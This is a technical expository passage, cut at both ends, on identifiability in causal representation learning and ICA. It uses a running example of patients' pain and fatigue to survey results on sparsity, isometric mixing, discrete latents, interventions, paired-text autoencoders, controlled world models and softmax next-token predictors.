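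Nearly every record comes with a time, a place or a caption that can serve as a context. The assumption that the mixing function stays the same across contexts is less plausible. Fewer nurses are around at night, so the same pain produces fewer recorded complaints. The stretching term then differs between day and night, and subtraction no longer removes it. We may not be able to tell from the records alone whether patients have less pain at night or whether fewer of their complaints are recorded.

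### Few connections

Another approach is to assume that each hidden variable affects only some of the observations, and to prefer the model with the fewest nonzero loadings. This picks the wrong model on the original ward, where u₁ and u₂ need three nonzero loadings and the true variables need four. Suppose the nurse also records grimacing, which depends only on pain, and yawning, which depends only on fatigue. The true model then has six nonzero loadings. Any rotation that mixes pain and fatigue adds a second loading to both grimacing and yawning and removes at most one from complaints and time in bed, so the rotated model has at least seven. The true model therefore has the fewest nonzero loadings, even if pain and fatigue are Gaussian.

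*On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for linear mixing, using only covariances. The result requires every pair of sources to influence sufficiently different sets of observations. Pain and fatigue on the original ward don't meet this condition, because they influence the same two observations.

For nonlinear mixing, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes "structural sparsity", which means that for every source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common. A source therefore doesn't need a symptom of its own. For example, if complaints depend on pain and anxiety, and time in bed depends on pain and fatigue, pain is the only cause they share. Combined with a training penalty on the number of connections, this condition makes independent sources componentwise identifiable.

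*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) points out that if even one source violates the condition, the original theorem guarantees nothing about any of them. The theorem also does not apply when some sources depend on each other or when there are more observations than sources. Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. For example, *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier sparsity result that needs neither independent sources nor a context variable.

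A recent version of the idea applies to concepts arranged in a hierarchy. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from "causal minimality", the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In its model of images, a high-level concept such as a bicycle constrains how lower-level concepts such as wheels and handlebars fit together. The sparsity condition is that each lower-level concept is the only component shared by some group of higher-level concepts. The higher-level concepts must also affect their components in sufficiently different ways.

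The proof works from the top of the hierarchy down. The words in an image's caption serve as contexts, and each word identifies the group of visual concepts that it influences. The intersections of these groups isolate single concepts, which then serve as contexts for the next level down. This gives componentwise identifiability at every level, but it depends on varied data. If knights and horses always appear together, the model learns them as one concept.

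Kong and colleagues applied the theory to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell. They trained sparse autoencoders on the generators' activations at three stages of generation and looked for causal links between the features. One feature from the earliest stage covered a cat's whole face, while another from the latest stage covered only its eyes. Changing these features changed the matching parts of the image. The features are useful for control, but the experiments do not test the theorem directly. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active in one image, whereas the theorem concerns how many connections each concept has, and Kong and colleagues treat the first as an approximation of the second. Nobody has a list of the true concepts behind the images to compare the features with, either.

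Sparse connections are plausible for eyes and wheels, but less so for the concepts people usually care about. For example, if a patient's general health directly affects every symptom that pain affects, then every set of pain's symptoms also has health as a common cause, and pain fails the condition.

### Mixing that preserves small distances

Researchers have also proved identifiability for restricted families of mixing functions. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* lists several, including piecewise linear and additive functions. One of the clearest results concerns local isometries, which preserve distances between nearby points. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an example: the sheet bends, but distances along its surface stay the same. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, state the theorem, which they credit to Horan and colleagues, in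 roughly this form:

Let S be a vector of independent, non-Gaussian variables with mean 0, each with a range that has no gaps. Let X = f(S), where f is smooth and invertible on its image, and Df(s)ᵀDf(s) = I at every point s. Suppose that f̃ and S̃ satisfy the same conditions and that f̃(S̃) has the same distribution as X. Then f = f̃ ∘ P, where P only reorders the variables and reverses some of their signs.

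Here Df(s) is the matrix that gives the change in each observation for a small change in each latent variable, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that equal small changes in any two latent variables move the observations by the same distance and in perpendicular directions.

The proof starts with the map from the true latent variables to the observations and back through the rival model. This map is a local isometry between two spaces of the same dimension, and Joseph Liouville showed that such a map can only rotate, reflect and shift. Linear ICA then removes the rotation. The theorem therefore excludes solutions that rotate each patient by an angle depending on p² + f², because they would rotate two similar patients at slightly different distances from the average by different amounts, which changes the distance between them. The scale is also fixed, so only the order and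 sign of the latent variables remain undetermined.

The ward doesn't meet the condition. One unit of pain moves complaints and time in bed by (2, 1), and one unit of fatigue moves them by (1, 2), so the two directions are about 37 degrees apart rather than 90. Even if they were perpendicular, Liouville's result means the condition would not allow any nonlinear mixing with two observations and two latent variables.

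The assumption is more plausible when there are thousands of observed variables, such as the pixels of an image, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. But pain and fatigue do not act in random directions. They affect many of the same symptoms, and recording more of those symptoms would not make their effects perpendicular.

### Hidden variables with a few possible values

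A hidden variable with two values can only have its labels swapped, whereas a continuous one can be stretched in infinitely many ways. In the simplest case, the one hidden variable is whether a patient is in pain, and several yes-or-no symptoms are independent of one another once we know its value. With two symptoms, the model has five unknowns: the share of patients in pain and the probability of each symptom with and without pain. The records contain only three independent numbers, so many models fit. With three symptoms, the model has seven unknowns and the records contain seven independent numbers.

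Matching counts do not guarantee a unique solution, but a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 does. Write the joint probability of the three symptoms as

P(a, b, c) = ∑ᵣ πᵣ αᵣ(a) βᵣ(b) γᵣ(c),

where r runs over R hidden states, πᵣ is the share of patients in state r, and the other factors are the probabilities of each symptom in that state. Let k_α be the largest number such that any k_α of the columns αᵣ are linearly independent, and define k_β and k_γ in the same way. The decomposition is unique up to the order of the states if

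k_α + k_β + k_γ ≥ 2R + 2.

If there are two states and every symptom's probability differs between them, each k is 2 and both sides equal 6. Three symptoms are therefore enough to recover the share of patients in each state and the probability of each symptom in each state, but not which state is pain.

Having several hidden variables brings back some of the ambiguity. Two binary variables have four joint states, which a learner can relabel in 24 ways. Eight of these relabellings do no more than swap the variables or reverse their values, and the other 16 mix the two variables together. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, exclude these mixtures by assuming that each observation depends on only some of the hidden variables. The hidden variables can cause one another, and their effects on the observations can be highly nonlinear. Under mild conditions, a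 single passive data set then identifies the model up to the labels of the hidden variables, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. The result extends to hidden variables with several ordered levels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that discrete variables also have more stable meanings. A designer who recovers pain on an unknown continuous scale cannot say where "severe pain" begins, whereas a discrete model includes that boundary. Their estimation method recovers the causal graph but cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. If pain and fatigue are the only hidden variables, for example, it cannot determine which causes the other, though interventions can help to do so.

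Discrete hidden variables suit diagnoses and school skills, two of the uses that Zhang and colleagues discuss, but they suit pain less well. Among patients in the "pain" group, those who hurt more complain more and stay in bed longer, so the symptoms remain correlated. The analyst could add hidden variables until the model fits, but the new ones might represent degrees of pain rather than separate concepts.

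### When the data fit but the concepts do not

Good fit is weak evidence for any of these assumptions. Suppose that the mixing really is linear and that pain causes some of the fatigue:

fatigue = 0.6 × pain + 0.8 × e,

where e is independent of pain and has variance 1. It might represent the effect of a poor night's sleep for other reasons. Substituting into the original equations gives

complaints = 2.6 × pain + 0.8 × e
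time in bed = 2.2 × pain + 1.6 × e.

This is a valid ICA model with independent sources. If the sources are not Gaussian, linear ICA will recover pain and e, and they will pass every test of independence. But e is only the part of fatigue that pain does not explain, while the nurse means all of a patient's fatigue. A machine told to reduce e would ignore patients exhausted by pain, and collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

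Other violations are easier to detect. If a third variable, such as the severity of an illness, contributes to both pain and fatigue, the ward's two observations may come from three independent sources. Linear ICA will then usually fail to find two independent combinations of the observations, and a test can show this with enough data. This check doesn't work with unrestricted nonlinear mixing and no context, because the Darmois construction can turn the two observations into independent variables even when there are three sources.

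The things people care about normally depend on each other in this way. For example, poor health lowers mood, and low mood makes people less likely to look after their health. Researchers have therefore replaced the independence assumption with weaker ones.

In the linear case, *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) examined how much of the independence assumption is necessary. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that it is enough for the sources to be "pairwise mean independent", meaning that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. For example, very tired patients could have much more variable pain than others, as long as their average pain is the same. Dropping this condition for even one source relative to another generally destroys identifiability.

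Under the weaker condition, non-Gaussian sources are no longer enough. Ribot and colleagues also require, for example, that all the sources have different fourth-order cumulants, which for variables with variance 1 are their excess kurtoses. In the uniform version of the ward, pain and fatigue both have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so this requirement fails. The 45-degree mixtures are then a false solution, because the average of w₂ is 0 at every value of w₁, and vice versa, so they are mean independent too. Mean independence also still rules out correlation, and pain and fatigue are correlated.

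Other approaches allow correlated concepts. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe an extension of nonlinear ICA in which the latent variables can depend on one another if the dependence is the same in every context. For example, pain could cause fatigue as long as it did so in the same way on all wards. Discrete models such as the one by Zhang and colleagues allow dependence without any contexts.

The remaining approach uses time. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) model a language model's activations as linear mixtures of concepts, each of which can depend on other concepts at the same word and on concepts at earlier words. They prove that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if earlier concepts influence later ones in enough different ways and the links among concepts are sparse. The sparsity condition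 rules out any concept that links both to another concept and to all of that concept's other neighbours. They acknowledge that language models are nonlinear inside but defend linearity as a useful approximation.

With these results, dependence between the hidden variables is much less of an obstacle than it was for Comon. But they assume stable dependence, discreteness or sparse links instead of independence, and someone still has to argue that these assumptions hold for pain and fatigue.

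### When an assumption is only roughly true

No real mixing function is exactly linear or a local isometry. Buchholz and Schölkopf investigated whether small violations of these assumptions cause only small errors, and found that the answer depends on which assumption is violated.

Some identifiability theorems are brittle. For example, some assume that the mixing function is piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces joined at their edges. With enough pieces, such a function can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, including the function behind a false solution. The theorem can therefore be correct but of little use, because no realistic amount of data could distinguish the true function from a piecewise linear approximation of a false one. Assuming that the mixing function is polynomial leads to the same problem.

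Buchholz and Schölkopf showed this with two Gaussian latent variables. Their mixing function was a piecewise linear approximation of a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre, similar to the false solutions built for the ward. In theory, the data determined this function up to a linear transformation. They then started training a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The signal in the data was too weak to overcome the autoencoder's bias toward simple functions.

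Linear ICA is more robust. Suppose that

x = As + ηh(s),

where h is a nonlinear function and η is a small number. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that a standard ICA method can recover sources whose mean correlation coefficient with the true ones is at least 1 − Cη². Halving the nonlinear part therefore cuts the largest possible shortfall to a quarter. The constant C depends on the mixing matrix and the distribution of the sources, and nobody can calculate it from the ward's records alone. The first-order error in the recovered directions also grows as the sources become closer to Gaussian.

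They prove a similar bound for mixing functions that are close to local isometries. The learner first has to find the model of the data that is closest to a local isometry, which is a hard optimisation problem, and then apply linear ICA. Li and colleagues compared three training tasks (reconstruction, contrastive learning and masked prediction) on the CausalVerse benchmark, and found that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the task they combined it with.

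Buchholz and Schölkopf's bounds cover errors in the mixing function but assume that the sources are exactly independent. The example in which pain causes fatigue gives some idea of the error when the sources are dependent. If pain explains 1% of the variance in fatigue, the source that ICA recovers in place of fatigue has a correlation of 0.995 with fatigue. If pain explains 36%, as in the equations above, the correlation falls to 0.8.

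## What interventions and actions add

A drug that lowers pain by one unit without changing fatigue reduces complaints by 2 and time in bed by 1, so it moves the ward's observations along the direction (2, 1). A drug that acts only on fatigue moves them along (1, 2). These directions are the loadings, up to scale. A nurse who has seen the effects of both drugs can therefore tell pain and fatigue apart even if both are Gaussian, in which case passive records alone would not determine the angle of rotation.

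The drugs' effects determine the rotation angle only if the learner assumes that each intervention changes a single hidden variable. Without that assumption, the learner can't reject the rotated model, in which the painkiller lowers w₁ and w₂ by about 0.71 each, because it describes the records just as accurately.

Real drugs may break the rule. Suppose the ward stocks a tonic that lowers pain and fatigue by one unit each, and a sedating painkiller that lowers pain by one unit but raises fatigue by one unit. The tonic changes only w₁, and the painkiller changes only w₂. A learner that applies the rule will recover w₁ and w₂ instead of pain and fatigue, and it can't detect the mistake from more records of the same two drugs. If the ward has only the tonic, the second direction is also undetermined.

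In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) build the rule into their idea of a variable by treating two variables as distinct if someone can intervene on each separately. Their example is a cell exposed to small molecules, where the rule requires each molecule to modify a single cellular mechanism. They do not expect every molecule to do this and suggest filtering out those that don't. They also describe a statistical test for consequences of the rule. Such a test can detect a drug that disturbs many mechanisms in a large system, but the tonic would pass because it does change a single variable of a model that fits.

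### Changing a mechanism

If pain causes some of the fatigue, even a perfectly selective painkiller eventually changes both. In the earlier equation, fatigue = 0.6 × pain + 0.8 × e, reducing pain by one unit reduces fatigue by 0.6 units, and the observations move parallel to the vector (2.6, 2.2). The rule therefore has to apply to mechanisms, so that an intervention changes the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged.

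Squires and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A soft intervention on fatigue changes how fatigue depends on its causes. Quieter nights, for example, might reduce the 0.6 to 0.3. A perfect intervention removes the dependence on pain but still lets fatigue vary from patient to patient. A do-intervention sets fatigue to one fixed value.

Three papers work out how many interventions a learner needs. Squires and colleagues treat linear mixing. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) allows nonlinear mixing but keeps linear equations and Gaussian noise among the hidden variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve et al., 2023) requires neither linear equations nor Gaussian noise. All three papers assume that the mixing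 function is invertible and the same in every data set, and that causes never form a loop.

| Result | Hidden variables and mixing | Interventions that suffice | Targets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear equations, linear mixing | One perfect intervention per variable, plus passive data | Unknown | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian equations, nonlinear mixing | One perfect intervention per variable, plus passive data | Unknown | Order and scale |
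| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any equations, nonlinear mixing | One perfect intervention per variable, plus passive data and a condition that excludes coincidences | Unknown | Order and a re-expression of each variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any equations, nonlinear mixing | Two different perfect interventions per variable | Unknown, but the learner knows which two data sets share a target | Order and a re-expression of each variable |

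The linear result rests on a subtraction. On the original ward, where pain and fatigue are independent, the inverse of the covariance matrix is [[5, −4], [−4, 5]]/9. An intervention that raises the variance of pain to 4 changes this inverse to [[8, −10], [−10, 17]]/36. The first minus the second is

[[4, −2], [−2, 1]]/12.

Every entry of the difference is a product of two entries of the vector (2, −1), divided by 12. Up to scale, that vector gives the coefficients in the formula for pain, (2 × complaints − time in bed)/3. So a learner that compares the two data sets gets the pointer to pain directly. If the target of the intervention has hidden causes, the difference contains two such vectors. The learner can therefore start with the variables that have no causes and work down the causal order.

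One intervention per variable is also the minimum in the worst case. Suppose that pain causes fatigue and the ward tests only a painkiller. The records with and without the drug then also fit a rival model whose hidden variables are pain and e = (fatigue − 0.6 × pain)/0.8, which are independent of each other. A perfect intervention on fatigue rules out this rival. It makes fatigue independent of pain, so e now depends on pain. In the rival model, the intervention would have created this dependence, which a perfect intervention cannot do because it only removes dependences.

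Soft interventions are not enough to identify every latent variable. If quieter nights reduce the effect of pain on fatigue from 0.6 to 0.3, they also reduce its effect on the variable fatigue − 0.1 × pain from 0.5 to 0.2. Both variables fit the same description, so the learner cannot tell which one is fatigue. It can still recover pain, which has no hidden causes here, and work out that pain comes before fatigue. Squires and colleagues prove more generally that one soft intervention per variable is enough to determine which variables are upstream of which, provided that each intervention changes more than the amount of noise.

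Identifiability may not require each intervention to target a single variable. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) proves identifiability from interventions on several variables at once, but only for linear mixing and do-interventions.

### Nonlinear mixing

Buchholz and colleagues start from the same comparison of log densities that works for contexts in passive data. Because the hidden variables are Gaussian, the comparison gives a quadratic function of them, and intervening on one mechanism tightly restricts that function's shape. Working down the causal order, they use these restricted shapes to show that any two models that fit must agree up to multiplication by a matrix. By the linear theorem, this matrix can only reorder and rescale the variables. Unlike the earlier theorem about contexts, their result allows one hidden variable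 to cause another, as when pain causes fatigue.

Counterexamples show which of the theorem's conditions matter. If every intervention changes only the noise in its target, any causal graph is compatible with the data. The theorem also fails if the noise can have an arbitrary distribution. Do-interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value, are enough for linear mixing but not for nonlinear mixing. A drug that eliminated pain would therefore be less informative than one that left some variation.

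Buchholz and colleagues tested a method that trains a neural network to distinguish passive data from data collected under each intervention. With five hidden variables, 100 observed ones and nonlinear mixing, its mean correlation coefficient was 0.99, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On images of five balls, whose coordinates were the hidden variables, the method scored 0.94 and the autoencoder 0.31. In a test with linear mixing, where the interventions changed variances but not averages, the method scored 0.90 with a linear encoder but only 0.05 with a neural-network encoder. The theorem covers this case, so the data determine the variables even though the network missed them. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the failure to training that does not reach the global optimum.

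Without linear equations or Gaussian noise, the theorem for any number of variables needs two interventions on each. Imagine two doses of a painkiller, each of which sets the distribution of pain regardless of its causes. For any observation x,

log p(x | high dose) − log p(x | low dose) = log p_high(pain) − log p_low(pain).

The stretching by the mixing function cancels as before, and so do the terms for fatigue, because fatigue responds to pain in the same way under both doses. If the right-hand side always rises or always falls with pain, then in any two models that fit both data sets, each model's pain variable must be a function of the other's and of nothing else. With only one dose, the learner has to compare it with passive data, in which pain still depends on its causes, and the terms don't cancel this simply for every variable. For two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues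 show that the remaining false solutions mix up which variable each intervention targets and require a precise coincidence between the mechanisms before and after the interventions.

The two-variable case was tested on 50 simulated systems by fitting a separate model for each possible causal graph and assignment of intervention targets. Only the models with the correct graph and targets recovered the latent variables, and in most cases these models also predicted held-out data best. A researcher who doesn't know the true graph or targets could therefore usually find the correct model by comparing predictions on held-out data.

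Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that no interventional data can identify the variables more precisely than this. If the pain variable is stretched, reversed or moved to another position in the list, every intervention on the original variable has a counterpart on the new one that has the same effect on the observations and touches no more variables. None of these changes affects the strength of any causal link, measured by how much the joint distribution changes when the link is cut. But nobody can tell from the data which variable is pain, so a designer who wants to lower pain still has to know that one of the drugs was a painkiller.

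Recovering only the causal graph can require less than recovering the hidden variables as well. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions for recovering the graph from at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, without knowing how many hidden variables there are.

### The same patient before and after

The theorems so far compare groups of patients. Records of the same patient before and after a change are harder to get but carry more information. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, assume that each intervention adds the same unknown amounts to the hidden variables of every patient, and that the second record comes before any knock-on effects. The learner then looks for an encoder f such that

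f(after) = f(before) + δ,

with one vector δ for each intervention. If the true changes point in enough different directions, f recovers the hidden variables up to an invertible matrix and a constant, whatever their distribution. If each intervention changes a single variable and the learner assumes so, only order, scale and the constant remain open.

If every drug changes both pain and fatigue, in varying proportions, the learner can recover the two only as a block and can't separate them. But if one group of drugs changes pain and fatigue, and another changes pain and anxiety, the learner can isolate pain even though no drug acts on it alone. This works because pain is the only variable in both blocks, and it requires the learner to know which drugs belong to the same group.

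The assumption that a drug lowers everyone's pain by the same amount is strong. It rules out stretching the scale unevenly, because equal changes have to stay equal.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to pairs of texts. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five concepts. The method doesn't require anyone to list these differences, but it assumes that the language model encodes concepts linearly, so that its activations are z = Ac for a vector of concepts c. It subtracts one text's activations from the other's, which removes every concept the texts share. A linear autoencoder then reconstructs the difference using as few active variables as possible.

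In the ward example, if half of the pairs differ only in pain and half only in fatigue, a code that uses pain and fatigue needs one active variable per pair, while a code that uses the 45-degree mixtures needs two. Choosing the sparser code therefore gives the right one. If pain and fatigue both change in every pair, by unrelated amounts, both codes need two active variables and sparsity cannot distinguish them. If pain and fatigue always change in the same proportion, the differences all lie along a single direction, and the two variables cannot be recovered even up to a linear transformation.

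The guarantee covers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. Its main condition is that, among the pairs that leave a given concept unchanged, every other concept must change at least once. No pair has to change only one concept. With pain, fatigue and anxiety, pairs that change two of the three are enough, as long as all three combinations occur. The concepts can also be correlated.

| Texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope (ordinary sparse autoencoder) | Linear probe trained on labels |
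|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

These are mean correlation coefficients for activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The advantage over GemmaScope is largest on correlated concepts that change one at a time, as the theory predicts. On refusal, the advantage is within the variation between runs, and the labelled probe scores much higher. Real texts may not satisfy the diversity condition, and the theorem also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly one variable per varying concept. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder as many variables as the activations have dimensions. They found that too many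 variables substantially lower recovery scores, even though steering accuracy (how well a learned direction reproduces the effect of changing a concept) improves.

### Agents that act

An agent produces its own before-and-after records, because it observes a state, acts and then observes the next state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when a model trained on such records recovers both the hidden state and the effects of actions. They assume that the state z follows

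next z = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action, and that the agent observes an unknown invertible function of z. The components of z are independent standard Gaussians, and their distribution stays the same over time. An encoder h turns each observation into a representation, also constrained to be standard Gaussian, and a predictor F uses this and the action to predict the next representation.

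The first condition concerns the state. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and measure how predictable each direction of the state is. The representation margin is

γ = (smallest eigenvalue of R) − (largest eigenvalue of R)².

Suppose the current state and the treatment predict 60% of the variance in the next hour's pain and 50% of the variance in fatigue. Then the margin γ is 0.5 − 0.6² = 0.14. The 0.6 is squared because a curved function of pain, such as pain², can be at most 36% predictable. A positive margin means that every straight direction is more predictable than any curved one, so training to predict well favours the straight ones. If fatigue were only 30% predictable, the margin would be negative and the guarantee would no longer hold.

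The second condition is that actions must vary among patients in the same state. Suppose that, on average, next pain = 0.9 × pain − 0.5 × dose, and the nurse always sets the dose to 0.6 × pain. The records then show only that next pain = 0.6 × pain. They would show the same if the drug did nothing, or if it were twice as strong and next pain = 1.2 × pain − dose. Zhang and colleagues measure the variation in actions that remains once the state is known, in the direction where it is smallest, and call this ρ.

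If γ and ρ are both positive, the best possible model satisfies

h(observation) = Qz
F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa,

where y is the current representation and Q is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection. The model can then predict the average effect of every action in every state, including combinations that never occur in the data.

A small ρ makes this guarantee fragile. For any small error δ on the usual actions, there is a predictor whose error on freely varied actions is δ/ρ. If the random part of the nurse's dosing has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2, then ρ = 0.04, and the error on freely varied doses can be 25 times the error on the usual ones. Such a large error is not typical, but the usual measure of accuracy would not reveal it.

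The experiments used two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear observation functions, and 100,000 transitions and five runs for each setting. In the first set, Zhang and colleagues varied γ from −0.26 to 0.24. Errors fell steadily as γ grew, with no jump at zero, which is consistent with the condition being sufficient but not necessary. In the second set, they kept γ between 0.118 and 0.140 and varied σ from 0 to 1. At σ = 0, the models predicted the effects of the usual actions accurately but those of other actions badly. When a planner used the models to choose among 210 action sequences, it often ended far from its goal at low σ and almost exactly on it at high σ. All the simulated systems obeyed the linear Gaussian assumptions, so the results provide little evidence about nonlinear dynamics.

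Even the ideal model does not determine Q, as can also happen in world models trained without actions. Q is the same rotation that mixed pain and fatigue on the original ward, so a model can predict the result of every treatment without its designers knowing which direction is pain. One selective drug with a known target would be enough to identify it. The drug's column of QB is the direction in which it moves the representation, and because Q is orthogonal, the same direction gives the weights for reading off pain. This assumes that pain and fatigue are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the drug's direction and the weights for pain can differ.

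### Which concepts can vary alone

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues compare a concept to the magnetism of an iron filing, which a magnet reveals but which nobody could discover by looking at the filing or weighing it. For some concepts, an intervention that reveals them is easy to find. A robot can push one ball without moving the others, and a translator can change a word's language while keeping its meaning.

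Pain is a harder case. A local anaesthetic comes close to a selective intervention, but it also numbs touch. If pain makes patients sleep badly and tiredness makes them feel more pain, then pain and fatigue cause each other, and the three theorems about interventions assume there are no such loops. A hospital also cannot raise patients' pain at random to see what happens. In all of these theorems, the learner does not need to know which variable a drug changes, but someone has to know that it changes only one. This is difficult to check for pain without already having a way to measure it.

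This approach may not work for concepts such as wellbeing. A selective intervention would have to change a person's wellbeing without changing their health, their mood or the company they keep. If wellbeing consists of such things, no intervention can do that, even in principle.

Paired texts may not get around this difficulty. A writer can describe the same patient with more or less pain and change nothing else, but this varies only the description of the pain. A model trained on such pairs could isolate a variable for whether a text reports pain, and that variable would be low for a patient in pain who is too frightened to complain.

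## What training by prediction fixes inside a model

Given a passage, an ordinary language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters based on the actual next token, without using selective drugs or matched pairs of texts. Two models could assign the same probabilities after every passage and still represent the passages differently. How much the representations can differ depends on how the models turn them into probabilities.

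### From equal predictions to a matrix

The last layer of a next-token predictor turns a passage x into a list of M numbers, f(x). The model also stores a list of M numbers, g(y), for each token y. The probability of y is given by a function called the softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / ∑ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form, and so do many image classifiers, with labels in place of tokens.

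Suppose that a small model completes the sentence "The patient is…" in a nurse's notes with "resting", "complaining" or "sleeping". Its representation of the earlier notes, f(x), consists of the pain and fatigue they imply, and its vectors for the three words are (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The logarithm of the odds of "complaining" against "resting" is 2 × pain + fatigue, and for "sleeping" against "resting" it is pain + 2 × fatigue. These are the ward's original equations, with log-odds in place of complaints and time in bed. If the notes imply 2 units of pain and 1 of fatigue, the log-odds are 5 and 4, and the probabilities are 72.7% for "complaining", 26.8% for "sleeping" and 0.5% for "resting". A second model gives the same probabilities if it represents these notes as (5, 4) and its vectors for the words are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

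Roeder and colleagues proved that an invertible matrix relates any two such models of equal width if their token vectors are varied enough. Here f′ and g′ denote the second model's functions.

1. Take two tokens a and b, and divide the first model's probability for a by its probability for b. The denominators cancel, so log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
2. The second model assigns the same probabilities, so f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).
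3. Do this for M pairs of tokens. Let the M differences g(a) − g(b) be the columns of a matrix L, and let L′ be the matching matrix for the second model. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is also invertible. Neither L nor L′ depends on the passage, so A is the same for every passage.

For the small model, A is [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]/3, and multiplying (5, 4) by A gives (2, 1). The first row of A contains the coefficients of the formula that recovers pain from complaints and time in bed.

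Step 4 assumes the diversity condition, which requires M pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and therefore at least M + 1 tokens. This is easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 numbers per passage.

A concept that is linearly separable in one model is therefore linearly separable in the other. If the rule "w·f(x) is above a threshold" picks out the patients in pain, the rule "(Aᵀw)·f′(x) is above the same threshold" picks out the same patients. The linear map A also keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.

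Single coordinates do not keep their meaning. The first number is pain in one of the small models and a mixture of pain and fatigue in the other. Lengths and angles change too. Adding a unit of pain and adding a unit of fatigue move f(x) equal distances in perpendicular directions, but they move f′(x) along (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are not perpendicular. Researchers often use the angle between two representations to measure their similarity, but that angle can differ between two models with identical predictions.

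This matters for anyone who wants to change a concept as well as read it. In the second model, the weights for reading pain are (2/3, −1/3), but an increase in pain moves the representation along (2, 1). A designer who adds the reading weights to the representation raises pain by 5/9 of a unit and lowers fatigue by 4/9. In the first model, both vectors are (1, 0), so adding the reading weights raises pain by one unit and leaves fatigue unchanged.

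Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to test how closely trained networks follow the theorem. This method finds the weighted sums of two representations that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible matrix connects the representations. In a simulated task with 18 classes, the average correlation rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks that matched the top and bottom halves of images, it increased with the amount of data and with the width of the hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

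They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more alike across the models than any of three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which does not strictly apply because the four models have different widths and do not make identical predictions.

The theorem covers only the last layer. Two networks can reach the same final representation by different routes, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. The models also have to agree on every passage of interest. For example, *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a circular orbit that fits an inverse-square force and a spring-like force equally well, so only a different experiment can distinguish them.

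### All equivalent models or none

Some of the numbers in a representation may not affect the predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by dropping the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same width.

A model's predictions can be written as a table with a row for every passage and a column for every token, where each entry is the log-odds of that token against a fixed reference token. Marconato and colleagues call the rank of this table, or its number of linearly independent columns, the model's effective complexity. It is the number of dimensions of the representation that the predictions depend on, and it cannot exceed the model's width. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and invertible matrices connect the parts of their representations that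 the predictions depend on, where the matrix for the tokens compensates for the matrix for the passages.

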